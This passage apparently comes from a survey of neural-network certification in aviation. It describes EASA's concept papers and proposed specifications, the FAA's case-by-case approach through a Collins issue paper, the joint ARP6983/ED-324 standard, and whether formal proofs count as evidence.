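Aviation has gone furthest in deciding what evidence to require for a neural network. Its software standards assume that engineers can trace each piece of code to a written requirement, which they cannot do for a network's weights. The standards also sort software into levels, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, through D, where it would cause a minor problem, to E, where it would not affect safety.

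In Europe, EASA started with general guidance. It published its first concept paper on machine learning in 2021, then a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), and further concept papers. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency would at first accept only networks that learned from labelled examples before entering service, and none at levels A or B. Applicants have to give a numerical bound on how well the network generalises beyond its training data and show that converting it for the aircraft's computer does not degrade it. A formal proof could help with both. Collins Aerospace (2023) used the bearing-life project mentioned earlier as the basis for proposing formal methods as a way to meet several of the agency's objectives. EASA is exploring the idea but has not required proofs.

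The binding rules are still in preparation. In a summary for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) says it published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a new version of its concept paper in June 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* adds that comments on the proposal closed in March, that the agency had not yet answered them, and that a second proposal will adapt the specifications to particular parts of aviation. According to EASA (2026), the June paper extends the guidance to systems that operate with no human present and to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a reward. Many controllers in the proofs described earlier learned this way, including the emergency-braking one, so the older guidance would not have fully covered them.

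In the conference paper, EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need its own approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but that a tool people rely on without such checks should need one. A language model whose proofs go through a small proof checker would seem to meet that condition, while one that drafts the specification would not unless people check the draft.

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one example, a small neural network from Collins that recommends a cruising altitude. It replaces a slower algorithm, the pilot can ignore it, and it is at level D. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, and submitted test results. The FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could satisfy the regulations and recorded this in an approved document called an issue paper.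 The evidence listed does not include a formal proof. Evans quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying that the purpose was to test the certification path and that the work with the FAA took more than a year.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence. They include how much the output changes when an input changes slightly (local robustness) and how the network behaves inside and outside its intended conditions (a property of the form x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y), both of which a network verifier can address directly. Others, such as the expected error and the level of confidence, are statistical.

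Both regulators take part in work on a joint standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, calls ED-324. The first release will cover only levels C and D, because there is no agreement yet on A and B. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE has listed the end of December 2026. Dmitrii Kirov of Collins described the standard as still under development in a 2026 keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*. The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates more on the development process than on the finished network. Formal proofs are evidence about the finished network, so this criticism may encourage their use.

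No regulator is publicly known to have certified a learned function based on a formal proof. In October 2025 AOPA, a US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that no safety-critical AI had been certified for civil aviation. The company Daedalean was then working with EASA and the FAA on a camera system that detects other aircraft. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first European approvals to be for warnings that an aircraft may overrun the runway, followed by traffic detection. EASA's September 2026 paper mentions no approval of either. The FAA's agreement with Collins on a learned function only settles which evidence is acceptable, and it relies on data and tests.
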